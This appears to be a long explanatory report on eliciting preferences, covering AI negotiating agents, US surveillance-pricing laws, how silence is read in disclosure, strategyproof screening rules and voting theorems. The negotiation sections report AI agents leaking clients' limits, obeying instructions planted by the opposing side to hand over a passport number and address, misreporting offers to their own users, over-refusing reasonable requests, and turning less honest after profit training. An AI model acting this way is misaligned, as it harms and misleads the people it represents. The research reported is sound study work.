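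*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested how revealing priorities affects AI agents negotiating the purchase of a car. The agents had to settle ten terms, including price, delivery, model and warranty. The same language model, Qwen3-235B, played both sides, and the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. They ran 100 negotiations in each condition and scored each side from 0, for a deal no better than walking away, to 1, for its ideal deal.

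When neither agent knew the other's priorities, their average scores added up to 1.096. When both had a ranked summary of the other's priorities, the total was 1.148. A related set of negotiations gives a more direct measure of missed trades, the distance from the nearest deal that neither side could improve on without harming the other. That distance fell from 0.084 to 0.053 when both sides had the summaries. Openness helped the agents find better trades, but only the buyers benefited. Their average score rose from 0.650 to 0.729, while the sellers' fell from 0.446 to 0.419.

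### How often AI negotiators leak

A person who uses an AI agent to negotiate has to trust it with information the other side wants. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) measured how well 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) kept such information private. Each model acted for a simulated client in 1,435 scenarios covering 18 kinds of negotiation, including refunds, hospital bills, rent deposits and private sales. The model knew the client's limit and other private facts, and negotiated with a program that used tactics such as false deadlines and questions about the limit.

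The models stated the client's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. All but one revealed the limit more often than they accepted a deal worse than it. In one scenario, an internet provider had offered a $140 credit. An agent running on Gemma-4-26B-A4B asked for $165 but added that its client would file a formal complaint if she didn't get at least $145. The provider settled at exactly $145. This model revealed the limit in only 2% of negotiations, one of the lowest rates.

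Liu tested the effect of leaking a client's limit with a simple rule-based negotiator. It averaged 0.70 on a scale where 0 is a deal at the client's limit and 1 is the best achievable deal. Adding one sentence that stated the limit reduced this average to zero. The drop was this large because the opposing program is designed to offer exactly the client's limit once it is disclosed, and then to make no further concessions. Liu describes this as harsher than current AI opponents. Two language models' scores also fell by about 0.3 when Liu added such a sentence to their first message, counting only scenarios in which they reached a deal both with and without the sentence and hadn't already leaked the limit.

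The opposing side can also plant instructions for the agent in its messages. In one case, it used a fake compliance check to instruct an agent running on Gemma-4-12B to confirm its client's passport number and home address, and the agent did. Across the 17 models, agents followed planted instructions in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that contained them.

Making agents more guarded can also make them refuse their clients' reasonable requests. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 models on keeping a client's secrets and on carrying out the client's reasonable requests, such as summarising her notes. Nine models leaked in 12% of conversations and wrongly refused a request in 14%. Three others leaked in only 3% but wrongly refused in 67%. The gap widened on new test items, where the first group leaked in 18% and wrongly refused in 9%, while the second leaked in 1% and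 wrongly refused in 82%. Li and Shi tried better instructions and further training, but reducing one kind of failure increased the other.

Liu found something similar with Qwen3.5-9B. Li and Shi's instructions reduced its breaches of duty but also cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%. Software that blocked unauthorised deals didn't prevent leaks, because it didn't check what the agent wrote. It might be safer to keep the limit in a separate program that approves or rejects each proposed deal, so that the agent never knows it. The other side might still work out the limit from the pattern of offers, a kind of leak that Liu didn't score.

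*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models, agents won 13.7% more on average when they could consult a simulated user. The gain seems to have come from what the user told the agent, since there was none when the user sent only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you". But the agents also misled or wrongly pressured their own users in 14.3% of games, for instance by reporting an offer of $52 when the real one was $48. Even a user who knows her own limit can approve a bad deal if her agent misreports the alternatives.

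### Whether the other side can use what it learns

Current AI negotiators are surprisingly bad at exploiting the information they have. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargain against copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap, with 80 trials per model in each condition. In some conditions, both sides had each other's reservation values. In others, only one side did, and the other had only the range containing its opponent's value.

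With all five models, the less-informed side got most of the gains, although theory predicts that the better-informed side will. The buyer took 58% to 70% of the available gains when only the seller knew both limits, and the seller took 62% to 68% when only the buyer knew them.

Lacking information seems to have made the agents bolder. Uninformed agents opened with offers beyond their opponent's true limit in about two-thirds of trials, whereas informed agents opened more modestly and conceded more. The informed agents also made misleading claims about their own limits, but gained little from them. Miceli-Barone and colleagues warn that the result may depend on using the same model on both sides and on the ranges they gave the agents. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, didn't show the effect.

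Cosentino and colleagues found a similar weakness with priorities. When only the seller knew what the buyer cared about most, the buyer's average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719 and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. When only the buyer knew the seller's priorities, neither score changed much. The agents' written reasoning showed that they usually identified the other side's priorities correctly, but they then tended to concede on those issues without getting enough in return. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone proposed than on how much either side cared about price. Requiring agents to name something they wanted in exchange for each concession didn't make the deals more efficient.

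It would be risky to rely on these results and reveal a limit, because an opponent needs very little skill to exploit one. Liu's program simply offers the limit and waits. Training can also overcome a model's weakness at exploiting limits. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its profit as a buyer who knows the seller's limit, and its share of the gains rose by 34 to 37 percentage points, depending on the training method. When they trained it as a seller, one method pushed the average price above what the product was worth to the buyer. The trained agents also became less honest, although nothing in the training rewarded deception.

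### Laws against surveillance pricing

Several American states have begun to restrict *surveillance pricing*, the use of personal data to charge people different prices for the same product. It differs from dynamic pricing, in which the price changes over time but is the same for everyone at any moment. *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026), by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, compares the three broad laws that states enacted that year.

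| | Maryland | Connecticut | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 October 2026 | 1 February 2027 | 1 August 2027 |
| Who and what it covers | Larger food shops and delivery services, for food exempt from sales tax | Retailers generally, and food delivery services | Anyone selling groceries, including household goods and pet food |
| Main ban | Using personal data to set a higher price | Using personal data gathered through technology to set a customised price | Using personal data in automated pricing so that prices vary between customers |
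| Main exceptions | Promotions, loyalty schemes, cost differences, and prices offered in exchange for data with the customer's consent | Discounts with prominently posted terms, loyalty schemes, and cost differences | Uniform public discounts, opt-in loyalty schemes, and cost differences |
| Who can enforce it | Attorney general, after giving the business 45 days to fix the problem | Attorney general | Attorney general, and customers, who can sue for triple damages |

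Connecticut also requires other businesses to disclose when they use personal data to raise an advertised price. New Jersey will ban new electronic shelf labels in food shops for a year starting in February 2027 while officials study them.

The exceptions for discounts affect how much the bans achieve. A shop that wants to charge one customer $5 and another $4 can set a listed price of $5 and send the second customer a coupon. Maryland's law may allow this, because it bans only the use of data to set higher prices and exempts promotional offers. New Jersey's law makes this harder by requiring discounts to be available to a broad group on public and uniform terms.

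New York's legislature passed a broader ban, the One Fair Price Act, in June 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it would prohibit businesses from using information such as purchase history, location or income to set individual prices, with exceptions for genuine discounts. The maximum penalty would be $5,000 for a first violation and at least $20,000 for later ones. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, because legislators removed a provision that would have let customers sue.

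Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed the bill on 13 November 2026, when Smalley reported that its supporters feared she would weaken it. She has until 31 December to act. New York governors can agree to sign a bill if lawmakers promise to change it the following year, and *Full list* (Clark, 2026) reports that Hochul made such deals on at least five of the 61 bills she decided in November. Until the bill becomes law, New York requires only a notice: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." New York City's council passed its own ban on 12 November, a month after Seattle's became law.

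### Arguments for and against bans

Campaigners give several reasons to ban surveillance pricing. EPIC's *New York Becomes Third State to Pass Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026) argues that it makes goods less affordable, invades privacy, exploits people when they are most vulnerable and can discriminate by race. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that shoppers have always benefited from being essentially anonymous when a shop sets its price, and that personal data takes this advantage away. The single-seller example supports his argument, since shoppers in it lose their whole surplus once the seller knows their values.

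Shoppers also struggle to protect themselves against a practice they can't see. Neil Saunders, a retail analyst interviewed in Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026), points out that online customers see only their own prices. A notice like New York's discloses that the seller used a customer's data, but not what she would have paid if it hadn't.

The main economic argument against bans is that personalised prices can help people whom a single price excludes. In the example with halving ranges, half the shoppers can buy only by proving that their values are low. When sellers compete, disclosure lowers the price for everyone. A ban that stopped customers from using their own data this way could leave them worse off.

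This objection is weaker against the laws that states have passed, because Ali and colleagues' results require customers to control what they reveal. The results don't apply when a company builds a profile from a customer's browsing history without her involvement. The laws' exceptions also preserve student discounts and similar offers, which are the nearest common equivalent to proving a range.

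It is also unclear how common surveillance pricing is. Saunders thinks it is not widespread among mainstream retailers, though it is becoming more common. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. The practice is hard to detect, which also makes bans harder to enforce. FPF notes that it is uncertain how a New Jersey court would calculate a customer's losses.

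Consent is not a reliable substitute for a ban. Maryland lets a shop offer a price in exchange for a customer's data, which could help her if several shops compete for her business. If only one shop is within reach and she must share all her data or none, Ali and colleagues' result implies that she can't gain from the choice, and she may lose if the shop takes her refusal as a sign that she can pay more. Liu and colleagues' cap on anonymous prices would protect her more directly, because if she refused, she would pay no more than if nobody had shared any data.

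## Deciding how silence will be read

A blank answer still affects the decision, because the elicitor has to interpret it somehow. If the assistant that schedules the Friday meeting assumes unlisted slots are taken, an employee who dislikes Friday evenings can avoid them by leaving them off her list. If it assumes they are free, she gains nothing by leaving them off, but a colleague who accidentally skipped that part of the form may get a meeting that conflicts with his train home. The rule for missing answers therefore helps determine who has a reason to withhold, and the elicitor should choose it before asking any questions.

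### Ballots with blanks

Suppose five committee members choose among A, B and C by Borda scoring, which gives 2 points to each voter's first choice, 1 to the second and 0 to the last. Three members rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, A, C. If everyone submits a full ranking, A beats B by 8 points to 7.

The two supporters of B could instead submit *truncated* ballots that list only B. These ballots would be truthful but incomplete. Whether they help B depends on how the count treats the options left blank.

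| How the count treats the two truncated ballots | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No blanks: everyone ranks all three) | 8 | 7 | 0 | A wins |
| Unranked options get 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 | B wins |
| Unranked options share the leftover points | 7 | 7 | 1 | Tie |
| Blanks follow the other three ballots, which all put A above C | 8 | 7 | 0 | A wins |
| The leftover point goes to B's closest rival | 8 | 7 | 0 | A wins |
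| Incomplete ballots don't count | 6 | 3 | 0 | A wins |

B's supporters gain by truncating if unranked options get no points, because A then loses the two points they would have given it. If unranked options share the leftover points, A loses only one point, but that is enough for a tie. Under the other three rules, B's supporters have no reason to truncate.

Anyone who chose between these rules after seeing the ballots could make A win, make B win or produce a tie without changing any votes. Announcing the rule beforehand prevents this and lets voters know how a blank will be counted.

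A's supporters can truncate too. If unranked options get no points and all five members list only their favourite, A wins by 6 points to 4, and the committee learns nothing about anyone's second choice.

Requiring full rankings wouldn't make the ballots honest. B's supporters could rank C second, which would give B 7 points, A 6 and C 2. They would then be misreporting their preferences instead of withholding them, and impossibility results show limits on how well any voting rule can prevent that. The requirement would also force a member who listed only B because she knew nothing about A or C to invent a preference between them.

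### How silence comes to mean the worst

People sometimes stop withholding even though nobody has announced how silence will be read. This can happen with *verifiable disclosure*, where a person can prove that what she reveals is true, so she can hide the information but can't fake it.

Suppose a city is closing a street for repairs and wants to pay each shopkeeper what the closure will cost her. Five shopkeepers will lose $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000. Each can prove her loss at no cost by showing her accounts. The city knows these five amounts but not who will lose which.

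If nobody shows her accounts, the city's best guess for each shopkeeper's loss is the average, $3,000. The two who will lose $4,000 and $5,000 do better by showing theirs. The other three will lose $2,000 on average, so the city lowers what it pays silent shopkeepers to that amount. The shopkeeper who will lose $3,000 then shows her accounts too. The average for the remaining two is $1,500, so the one who will lose $2,000 also shows hers. Only the shopkeeper with the smallest loss is still silent, and the city can work out that she will lose $1,000. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

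Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that it works even with a single seller. In his example, a box holds up to 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many. He can't lie about the number, but he can be vague. If he says that the box contains at least six apples, buyers conclude that it contains exactly six, because if it held seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that it is empty. So he does best by stating the exact number. On this argument, a law against lying is enough to make sellers disclose what they know, and a law requiring disclosure would add nothing.

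Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misstate them. His proof also applies to the city's payments. No shopkeeper accepts less than her true loss, because she could always prove it. If the city draws correct conclusions on average, its payments add up to the shopkeepers' total losses. Nobody can then receive more than her loss, since someone else would have to receive less. The city must therefore assume that anyone who hides something has the smallest loss consistent with what she has shown, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

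Unravelling gives the elicitor accurate information but takes away people's privacy. If a scheduling assistant assumes that anyone who hasn't shown a calendar clash is free, an employee with a job interview on Tuesday has to reveal that she has an appointment or risk missing it.

### Where unravelling stops

The argument applies directly to few preferences, because people can rarely prove what they want. Grossman distinguishes a claim about the number of oranges in a box, which anyone can check by counting, from a claim that a product will make the buyer happy. A shopkeeper may be able to prove from her accounts what the closure will cost her, but she can't prove how much she will mind the noise. The elicitor must also know whether each person would want to overstate or understate their preference. The city reads silence as a small loss because every shopkeeper wants a larger payment, whereas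 a shop setting personal prices would read a customer's silence as willingness to pay a lot, because customers want lower prices.

Even when proof is possible, some people may have none to show. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) explains that company managers can keep bad news to themselves because investors can't tell a manager who is hiding something from one who hasn't learned anything.

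Suppose the street has five more shopkeepers, whose losses also run from $1,000 to $5,000 but who keep no accounts. The city can't tell them from shopkeepers who are hiding their accounts, so the unravelling now stops early. The shopkeepers who can prove losses of $3,000 or more do so. The two who could prove losses of $1,000 and $2,000 stay silent, as do the five without accounts. These seven will lose $18,000 between them, so the city pays each the average, about $2,571. This is an equilibrium, because a shopkeeper who can prove a loss of $2,000 prefers to stay silent and get $2,571, and one who can prove a loss of $3,000 prefers to show it.

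The two who hide their accounts gain about $2,143 in total, and the five without accounts lose the same amount, an average of $429 each. In *Disclosure models*, Jiang (2025) calls this gain the benefit of the doubt. Managers with bad enough news can hide it, although investors remain sceptical when a company says nothing.

Milgrom's proof excludes this situation by assuming that the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know". An elicitor can sometimes satisfy this assumption by asking only for records that it knows everyone has.

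Unravelling is also incomplete when the elicitor can't take in everything. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only a few of the facts a salesman could report. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of these. If a form has room for three reasons to oppose a project, the elicitor can infer that a resident's unlisted reasons are no stronger than the weakest one she listed. The elicitor can't infer that she has no other reasons.

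People may even withhold good news. Harbaugh and To (2005) studied cases in which the audience already has some information about the speaker. Among people with good news, the weakest have the most to gain by announcing it, so an announcement can make the speaker look worse. They tested the theory by looking at when academics call themselves "Dr" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course syllabi. In their model, someone with good news can benefit if a third party reports it or a rule requires her to disclose it, because she then doesn't look too eager. An elicitor who asks everyone for the same information can similarly let people share good news without looking too eager.

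### Whether readers are sceptical enough

The unravelling argument depends on whoever reads the answers drawing the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then had to act on what the sender had or hadn't disclosed. The researchers also asked players what they believed, to tell whether a mistake came from a wrong belief or from failing to act on a correct one.

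Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable facts. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback. Their stated beliefs showed the same error as their actions, so they seem to have misjudged what silence meant.

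A small error of this kind is enough to stop the unravelling. Suppose only the first five shopkeepers are on the street, and the two with the smallest losses haven't shown their accounts. Those two lost an average of $1,500. If the city generously guesses $2,500, both gain by staying silent. If the city never learns the true losses, it gets no feedback to correct its guess.

*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) compares an elicitor who commits to a policy for rewarding evidence with one who sets the reward after seeing the evidence. The person providing the evidence always wants the highest reward. Under certain natural conditions, both approaches lead to the same outcome, so a perfectly rational elicitor gains nothing by committing in advance. Real elicitors are still better off with a fixed rule. Jin and colleagues' receivers would have done better to follow a sceptical rule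 than to trust their own judgement, and a committee chair who prefers B has a reason to choose the scoring rule late.

### An admissions rule that allows for hidden scores

Software that screens college or loan applications needs an explicit rule for missing information. In *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2021), Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues designed such rules for cases where some applicants hide information and others never had it.

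They give the example of an American college that accepts either of two admissions tests, the SAT or the ACT. Some applicants take both and report only the better result. The college can't distinguish them from applicants who took only one test, perhaps because their school required it. The table shows their figures for 800 applicants, with 100 in each row. An applicant is "qualified" if the college would want to accept her if it knew everything about her.

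| SAT | ACT | Qualified, out of 100 | Best decision if nobody hides a score | Best decision if applicants can hide scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 90 | Accept | Accept |
| High | Low | 70 | Accept | Accept |
| Low | High | 30 | Reject | Reject |
| Low | Low | 10 | Reject | Reject |
| High | None | 60 | Accept | Accept |
| None | High | 60 | Accept | Reject |
| Low | None | 20 | Reject | Reject |
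| None | Low | 20 | Reject | Reject |

If nobody hid anything, the college would do best to accept every group in which most applicants are qualified. It would make 200 mistakes, counting unqualified applicants accepted and qualified ones rejected. But under this rule, an applicant with a low SAT score and a high ACT score can get in by reporting only the ACT. If all 100 applicants in that group do so, the college makes 240 mistakes.

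The best rule that accounts for applicants hiding scores makes 220 mistakes. It rejects everyone who reports only a high ACT score, including 60 qualified applicants who may have hidden nothing. The college can safely accept applicants who report only a high SAT score, because those hiding a low ACT score would be accepted even if they reported it.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a rule *truthful* if hiding information never improves an applicant's result. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the rule accepts an applicant who reports *x*, and 0 if it rejects her. The rule is truthful if

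*f*(*x*) ≥ *f*(*x′*)

whenever an applicant with the information *x* could report *x′* by leaving something out. The college loses nothing by considering only truthful rules. Although the revelation principle can fail when evidence limits what people can claim, it holds here, because an applicant who could hide one score and then another could also hide both at once.

### Three ways to build a truthful rule

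The *minimum-cut* method finds the truthful rule that makes the fewest mistakes, provided that the college knows how many applicants have each combination of scores and how many of them are qualified. It represents each combination as a point in a network. Accepting a combination adds a penalty of one for each unqualified applicant who has it, and rejecting it adds a penalty of one for each qualified applicant. Wherever an applicant could turn one combination into another by hiding a score, the method adds a link with an infinite penalty, which rules out rejecting the first combination while accepting the second. It then cuts the network into an accepted part and a rejected part with the lowest total penalty, a standard problem that computers can solve efficiently.

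In the admissions example, only two groups cause difficulty. For applicants with a low SAT score and a high ACT score, the penalty is 70 for accepting and 30 for rejecting. For those with only a high ACT score, it is 40 for accepting and 60 for rejecting. Minimizing the penalty for each group separately would mean rejecting the first and accepting the second, for a total of 70, but the infinite link forbids this combination. The method rejects both groups because the total penalty is 90, compared with 110 for accepting both.

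Minimum cut works less well when applicants answer many questions. Few applicants then give exactly the same combination of answers, so the method has little data on each combination and can't evaluate one that isn't in the data.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues' second method, *hill climbing*, combines several simpler classifiers. Each uses a fixed set of answers and rejects anyone who hasn't given all of them. One might use only income, and another both income and savings. An applicant gets in if any classifier accepts her. Giving an extra answer may get her accepted by another classifier, but it can't change the decision of one that already accepts her. Krishnaswamy and colleagues proved that every truthful rule is equivalent to a collection of this kind. The best rule in the admissions example needs just one classifier, which accepts anyone with a high SAT score and ignores the ACT.

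In each round of training, the method refits each classifier in turn to the applicants whom all the others reject, since the classifier's decision matters only for them. Training stops when another round no longer reduces the number of mistakes.

The third method adapts logistic regression, a common statistical technique that multiplies each answer by a weight, adds up the results and accepts applicants whose total is high enough. Krishnaswamy and colleagues code every answer as zero or more, count a missing answer as zero and prevent negative weights by resetting them to zero during training. As a result, leaving out an answer can never raise an applicant's total.

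This would make it ignore information that counts against applicants, such as debt. To use such information, the lender can reverse the scale. If the largest debt on the scale is $50,000, an applicant who owes $10,000 is credited with the $40,000 she doesn't owe. An applicant who leaves the question blank is credited with nothing, just as if she owed $50,000. The method applies Milgrom's extreme scepticism to each question separately.

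### Accuracy on credit data

Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested these methods on credit-approval data from Australia, Germany, Poland and Taiwan. They selected equal numbers of approvals and refusals, so guessing would be right about half the time. They then deleted 20% of the answers at random to represent information missing for innocent reasons. For comparison, they filled each blank with the average or most common answer and used ordinary logistic regression. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions when the methods could use every question and the researchers had grouped numerical answers into bands.

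| Method | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, nobody hides anything | 80.9 | 65.9 | 78.3 | 69.7 |
| Ordinary regression, applicants hide whatever hurts them | 72.3 | 55.4 | 50.3 | 50.1 |
| Regression without negative weights | 80.5 | 65.3 | 77.3 | 66.7 |
| Hill climbing with 60 small sets of questions | 78.2 | 62.0 | 72.4 | 64.4 |
| Minimum cut | 53.4 | 50.3 | 49.9 | 55.0 |

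The last three rows are the same whether or not applicants are strategic, because those methods give them no reason to hide anything. Forbidding negative weights lowered accuracy by at most three percentage points compared with ordinary regression under full reporting. When applicants hid information, ordinary regression's accuracy fell by between 9 and 28 points, and in Poland and Taiwan it did no better than guessing. Minimum cut did poorly with so many questions, but with only four it was right 63% to 79% of the time, close to the other two truthful methods.

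Ordinary regression failed because applicants gained by leaving a question blank when their real answer was worse than the one the software would fill in. Hiding answers did little damage where the filled-in answers counted against applicants. With four ungrouped questions in the Australian data, accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 79.1%.

Another common approach, which trains a separate model for each combination of available answers, did worse, with accuracy falling from 80.8% to 54.5% on the same four Australian questions. As with hill climbing, applicants could pick the model that favoured them, but the training of these models didn't account for that choice.

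The strategic applicants in these tests were simulated and knew exactly how the software worked. Real applicants would probably exploit an ordinary rule less thoroughly, at least until they had learned how it treated blanks. The methods were also trained on data from past applicants who had hidden nothing. A lender whose records already contain strategic blanks would face a harder problem, which Krishnaswamy and colleagues do not solve.

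### Choosing a default

The street with ten shopkeepers shows what different defaults cost and who pays. Their true losses total $30,000, and only five of them have accounts. The table assumes that anyone with accounts will hide them if she gains by doing so.

| What the city pays for silence | Who gains by hiding accounts | Average effect on those without accounts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
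| Nothing (exclusion) | Nobody | $3,000 too little | $15,000 |
| $1,000 (least favourable reading) | Nobody | $2,000 too little | $20,000 |
| $2,571 (average loss of those who stay silent) | Those losing $1,000 or $2,000 | $429 too little | $30,000 |
| $3,000 (neutral value) | Those losing $1,000 or $2,000 | Correct | $33,000 |
| $5,000 (estimate from those who answer) | Everyone losing less than $5,000 | $2,000 too much | $50,000 |

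**Exclusion** gives everyone with accounts a strong reason to show them, but it is the harshest default for shopkeepers who have none. Exclusion works differently when the elicitor averages opinions. If the city asks how many weeks the closure should last and averages the replies, leaving out silent people amounts to assuming they agree, on average, with those who replied. Someone with a typical view loses little by staying silent, but groups that often don't reply, perhaps because the form isn't in their language, lose their influence.

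**A neutral value** is fair on average to people who can't answer, but not to each of them. A shopkeeper without accounts gets $3,000 whether she will lose $5,000 or $1,000. It also rewards people for hiding their true answer when that answer would leave them worse off than the neutral one. Taxpayers cover the extra $3,000 here, but if the city had a fixed budget, the money would come from the other shopkeepers.

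**An estimate from similar people** can be more accurate, but it matters whose answers the elicitor uses. Suppose the city pays silent shopkeepers the average loss of those who show their accounts. If all five show them, the average is $3,000, so the two with the smallest losses stop showing theirs. The average for the remaining three is $4,000, which gives the shopkeeper who will lose $3,000 a reason to hide her accounts too. The average then rises to $4,500, and the shopkeeper who will lose $4,000 also hides hers. This is unravelling in reverse, and it ends with only the shopkeeper who will lose $5,000 showing her accounts and the city paying everyone $5,000.

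The city can avoid this spiral by estimating from older records that nobody had a reason to distort. Comparing a silent baker with other bakers may improve the estimate, but a baker who will lose more than most and can't prove it still gets too little, and one who will lose less than most still gains by hiding her accounts.

Reading silence in the least favourable way removes the reason to hide information, but it also penalises people who aren't hiding anything. Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may harm people with more missing data, and compare them to immigrants who can't get a credit card because they have no credit history. They consider this partly unavoidable, because if someone could be accepted without providing any information, everyone could be accepted by hiding everything. A rule that treats every blank alike can still disadvantage any group that tends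 to have more gaps in its records.

A harsh default may also change who takes part. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* studies candidates who apply only if they expect the benefits of passing a screening to outweigh the burden of applying. If shopkeepers without accounts expect to receive $1,000 for a week of paperwork, some won't claim. The city might then see complete accounts with nearly every claim and wrongly conclude that its rule harms hardly anyone.

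Interpreting silence in the least favourable way is therefore reasonable only if nearly everyone can answer. If many people can't, it is fairer to pay each silent shopkeeper the group's average loss and accept that a few will hide their accounts. To estimate that average, the city needs to know roughly how many shopkeepers have no accounts, which it could learn by visiting a small random sample of shopkeepers.

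It is often better to reduce the number of people who can't answer. The city could accept bank statements or till receipts instead of full accounts. Grossman suggests that sellers who can't prove a product's quality can offer a guarantee against something buyers will be able to observe later, such as a car breaking down. Similarly, shopkeepers without accounts could start recording their takings now, and the city could pay them after the closure for any drop.

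The college could pay for every applicant to take both tests and then reject anyone who left out a score. If the applicants who now take only one test turned out like those who take both, the college would make about 160 mistakes per 800 applicants instead of 220, and nobody would lose a place for having taken the wrong test.

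## Combining answers without payments

Deciding in advance how to read blanks doesn't stop people from giving false answers. B's two supporters on the committee of five could still win the Borda count for B by falsely ranking C second. An elicitor who can charge or pay people can sometimes make such lies unprofitable. Many elicitors can't use payments, because they have no budget or because selling influence over the decision would be wrong, so they have to rely on their choice of aggregation rule.

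### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Suppose a rule takes people's rankings, allows every possible ranking, and picks a single winner without using chance. If it has three or more possible outcomes, it is either manipulable (not strategyproof) or a dictatorship, in which one person always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently in the 1970s, and the theorem is stated in Gibbard (1977), *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*. No such rule can therefore remove every incentive to lie unless it gives one person all the power or limits the possible outcomes to two or fewer.

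Changing the form of the ballot doesn't help. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) proved a more general result that also covers scores, ticks, blank ballots and any other message. Outside the same trivial cases, some people will have no message that is best whatever the others send, so they have to guess what the others will do.

The theorem shows that lying sometimes gets voters a result they prefer, but not how often. B's supporters can count on their lie working only if they know that the contest is close and that A's supporters will be honest. If A's three supporters also lie by ranking C second, A wins with 6 points, and C, which everyone likes least, comes second with 5. An elicitor who has to use a manipulable rule can at least keep early votes secret, so that people don't know which lies would work.

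### Why only a dictatorship is left

*Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny, 2001) gives a short proof that starts with a strategyproof rule under which each of three or more options can win. Suppose A wins, and then one voter changes her ranking without moving A below any option it used to be above. A must still win. If B won instead, her old ranking must have put A above B, or she would have gained by submitting the new one. But then her new ranking also puts A above B, so if it were her true ranking, she would gain by submitting the old one.

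It follows that an option wins if everyone ranks it first, and that B can't win if everyone prefers C to B.

Now suppose everyone ranks A first and B last, so A wins. Then the voters, one at a time, move B to the top of their rankings. B wins once everyone ranks it first, so at some point a single voter, whom we'll call Ruth, switches the winner from A to B by making this change.

Just before Ruth's switch, she still ranked A first and A won. Reny shows that A still wins if the voters before her move it to the bottom of their rankings and those after her move it down to just above B. If everyone next ranks C above B and the voters after Ruth then swap A and B, the swap could only change the winner from A to B. But B can't win when everyone prefers C to B. So A wins even though everyone except Ruth ranks it last.

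A must therefore win whenever Ruth ranks it first. By the same argument, every other option has someone who can make it win by ranking it first. That person must always be Ruth, since two people with different favourites can't both get their way. Ruth's favourite therefore always wins, which makes her a dictator. The proof needs a third option, C, so it fails when there are only two.

### Majority votes and random draws

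A majority vote between two options is strategyproof. A false vote either changes nothing or elects the option the voter likes less, and abstaining only deprives her favourite of a vote. The drawback is that someone has to pick the two options, and that choice can determine the winner. If the committee's chair leaves A off the ballot, B beats C by five votes to none, but if the chair leaves C off, A beats B by three to two.

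Another way out is to pick a *random dictator*. Gibbard describes putting all the ballots in a hat and drawing one, and the first choice on that ballot wins. In the committee, A would win with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then the voter gets whatever she put first, so she can't gain by lying or leaving it blank.

This rule can't choose a compromise that is nobody's favourite. Suppose five people each have a different favourite, worth 10 to them and nothing to the others, and a sixth option is worth 9 to everyone. The draw never picks the sixth option, so each person gets 2 on average instead of 9.

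A system can also pick two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. This is strategyproof too, but it may produce a result that nobody wants. If the committee adds an option D that all five members rank last, there is a one-in-six chance that they have to choose between C and D. C then wins, although everyone prefers both A and B.

Other uses of chance are not much better. Gibbard proved that if nobody ranks two options equally, every strategyproof rule is a lottery over rules in which either one person's ballot decides or only two options can win. With three or more options, if the rule also never picks something that everyone ranks below another option, it must be a random dictatorship, which draws one person's ballot and follows it, though some ballots may be more likely to be drawn than others. Gibbard calls such lotteries "grossly defective as a way of making community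 decisions". That seems right for a big decision made once, but a team that chooses a restaurant every week could reasonably draw a ballot from a hat.

### The median rule

The theorem assumes that people might rank the options in any order, which is often unrealistic when the options lie along a scale. Suppose five neighbours share a garden and must decide what percentage of it to keep as lawn. Their ideal percentages are 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90. Each likes a result less the further it is from her ideal in either direction, so the neighbour who wants 10 would not rank 90 second. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*.

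If the neighbours use the mean, the result is 42, and the one who wants 60 can raise it to 50 by reporting 100. The others can exaggerate too. If the three who want the least lawn report 0 and the other two report 100, the mean is 40, and none of them can do better by changing only her own answer. This is close to the original 42, but the answers now show only whether each neighbour wants more or less than 40.

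The median, or middle answer, is 30. The table shows what each neighbour can achieve by answering falsely or not at all, if the others answer honestly. When one neighbour doesn't answer, four answers remain, and the rule takes the lower of the two middle ones.

| Ideal | Honest answer | False answer below her ideal | False answer above her ideal | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 or more | 30 |
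| 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 or more | 30 |
| 30 | 30 | Less than 30 | More than 30 | 20 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 or less | 30 | 20 |
| 90 | 30 | 30 or less | 30 | 20 |

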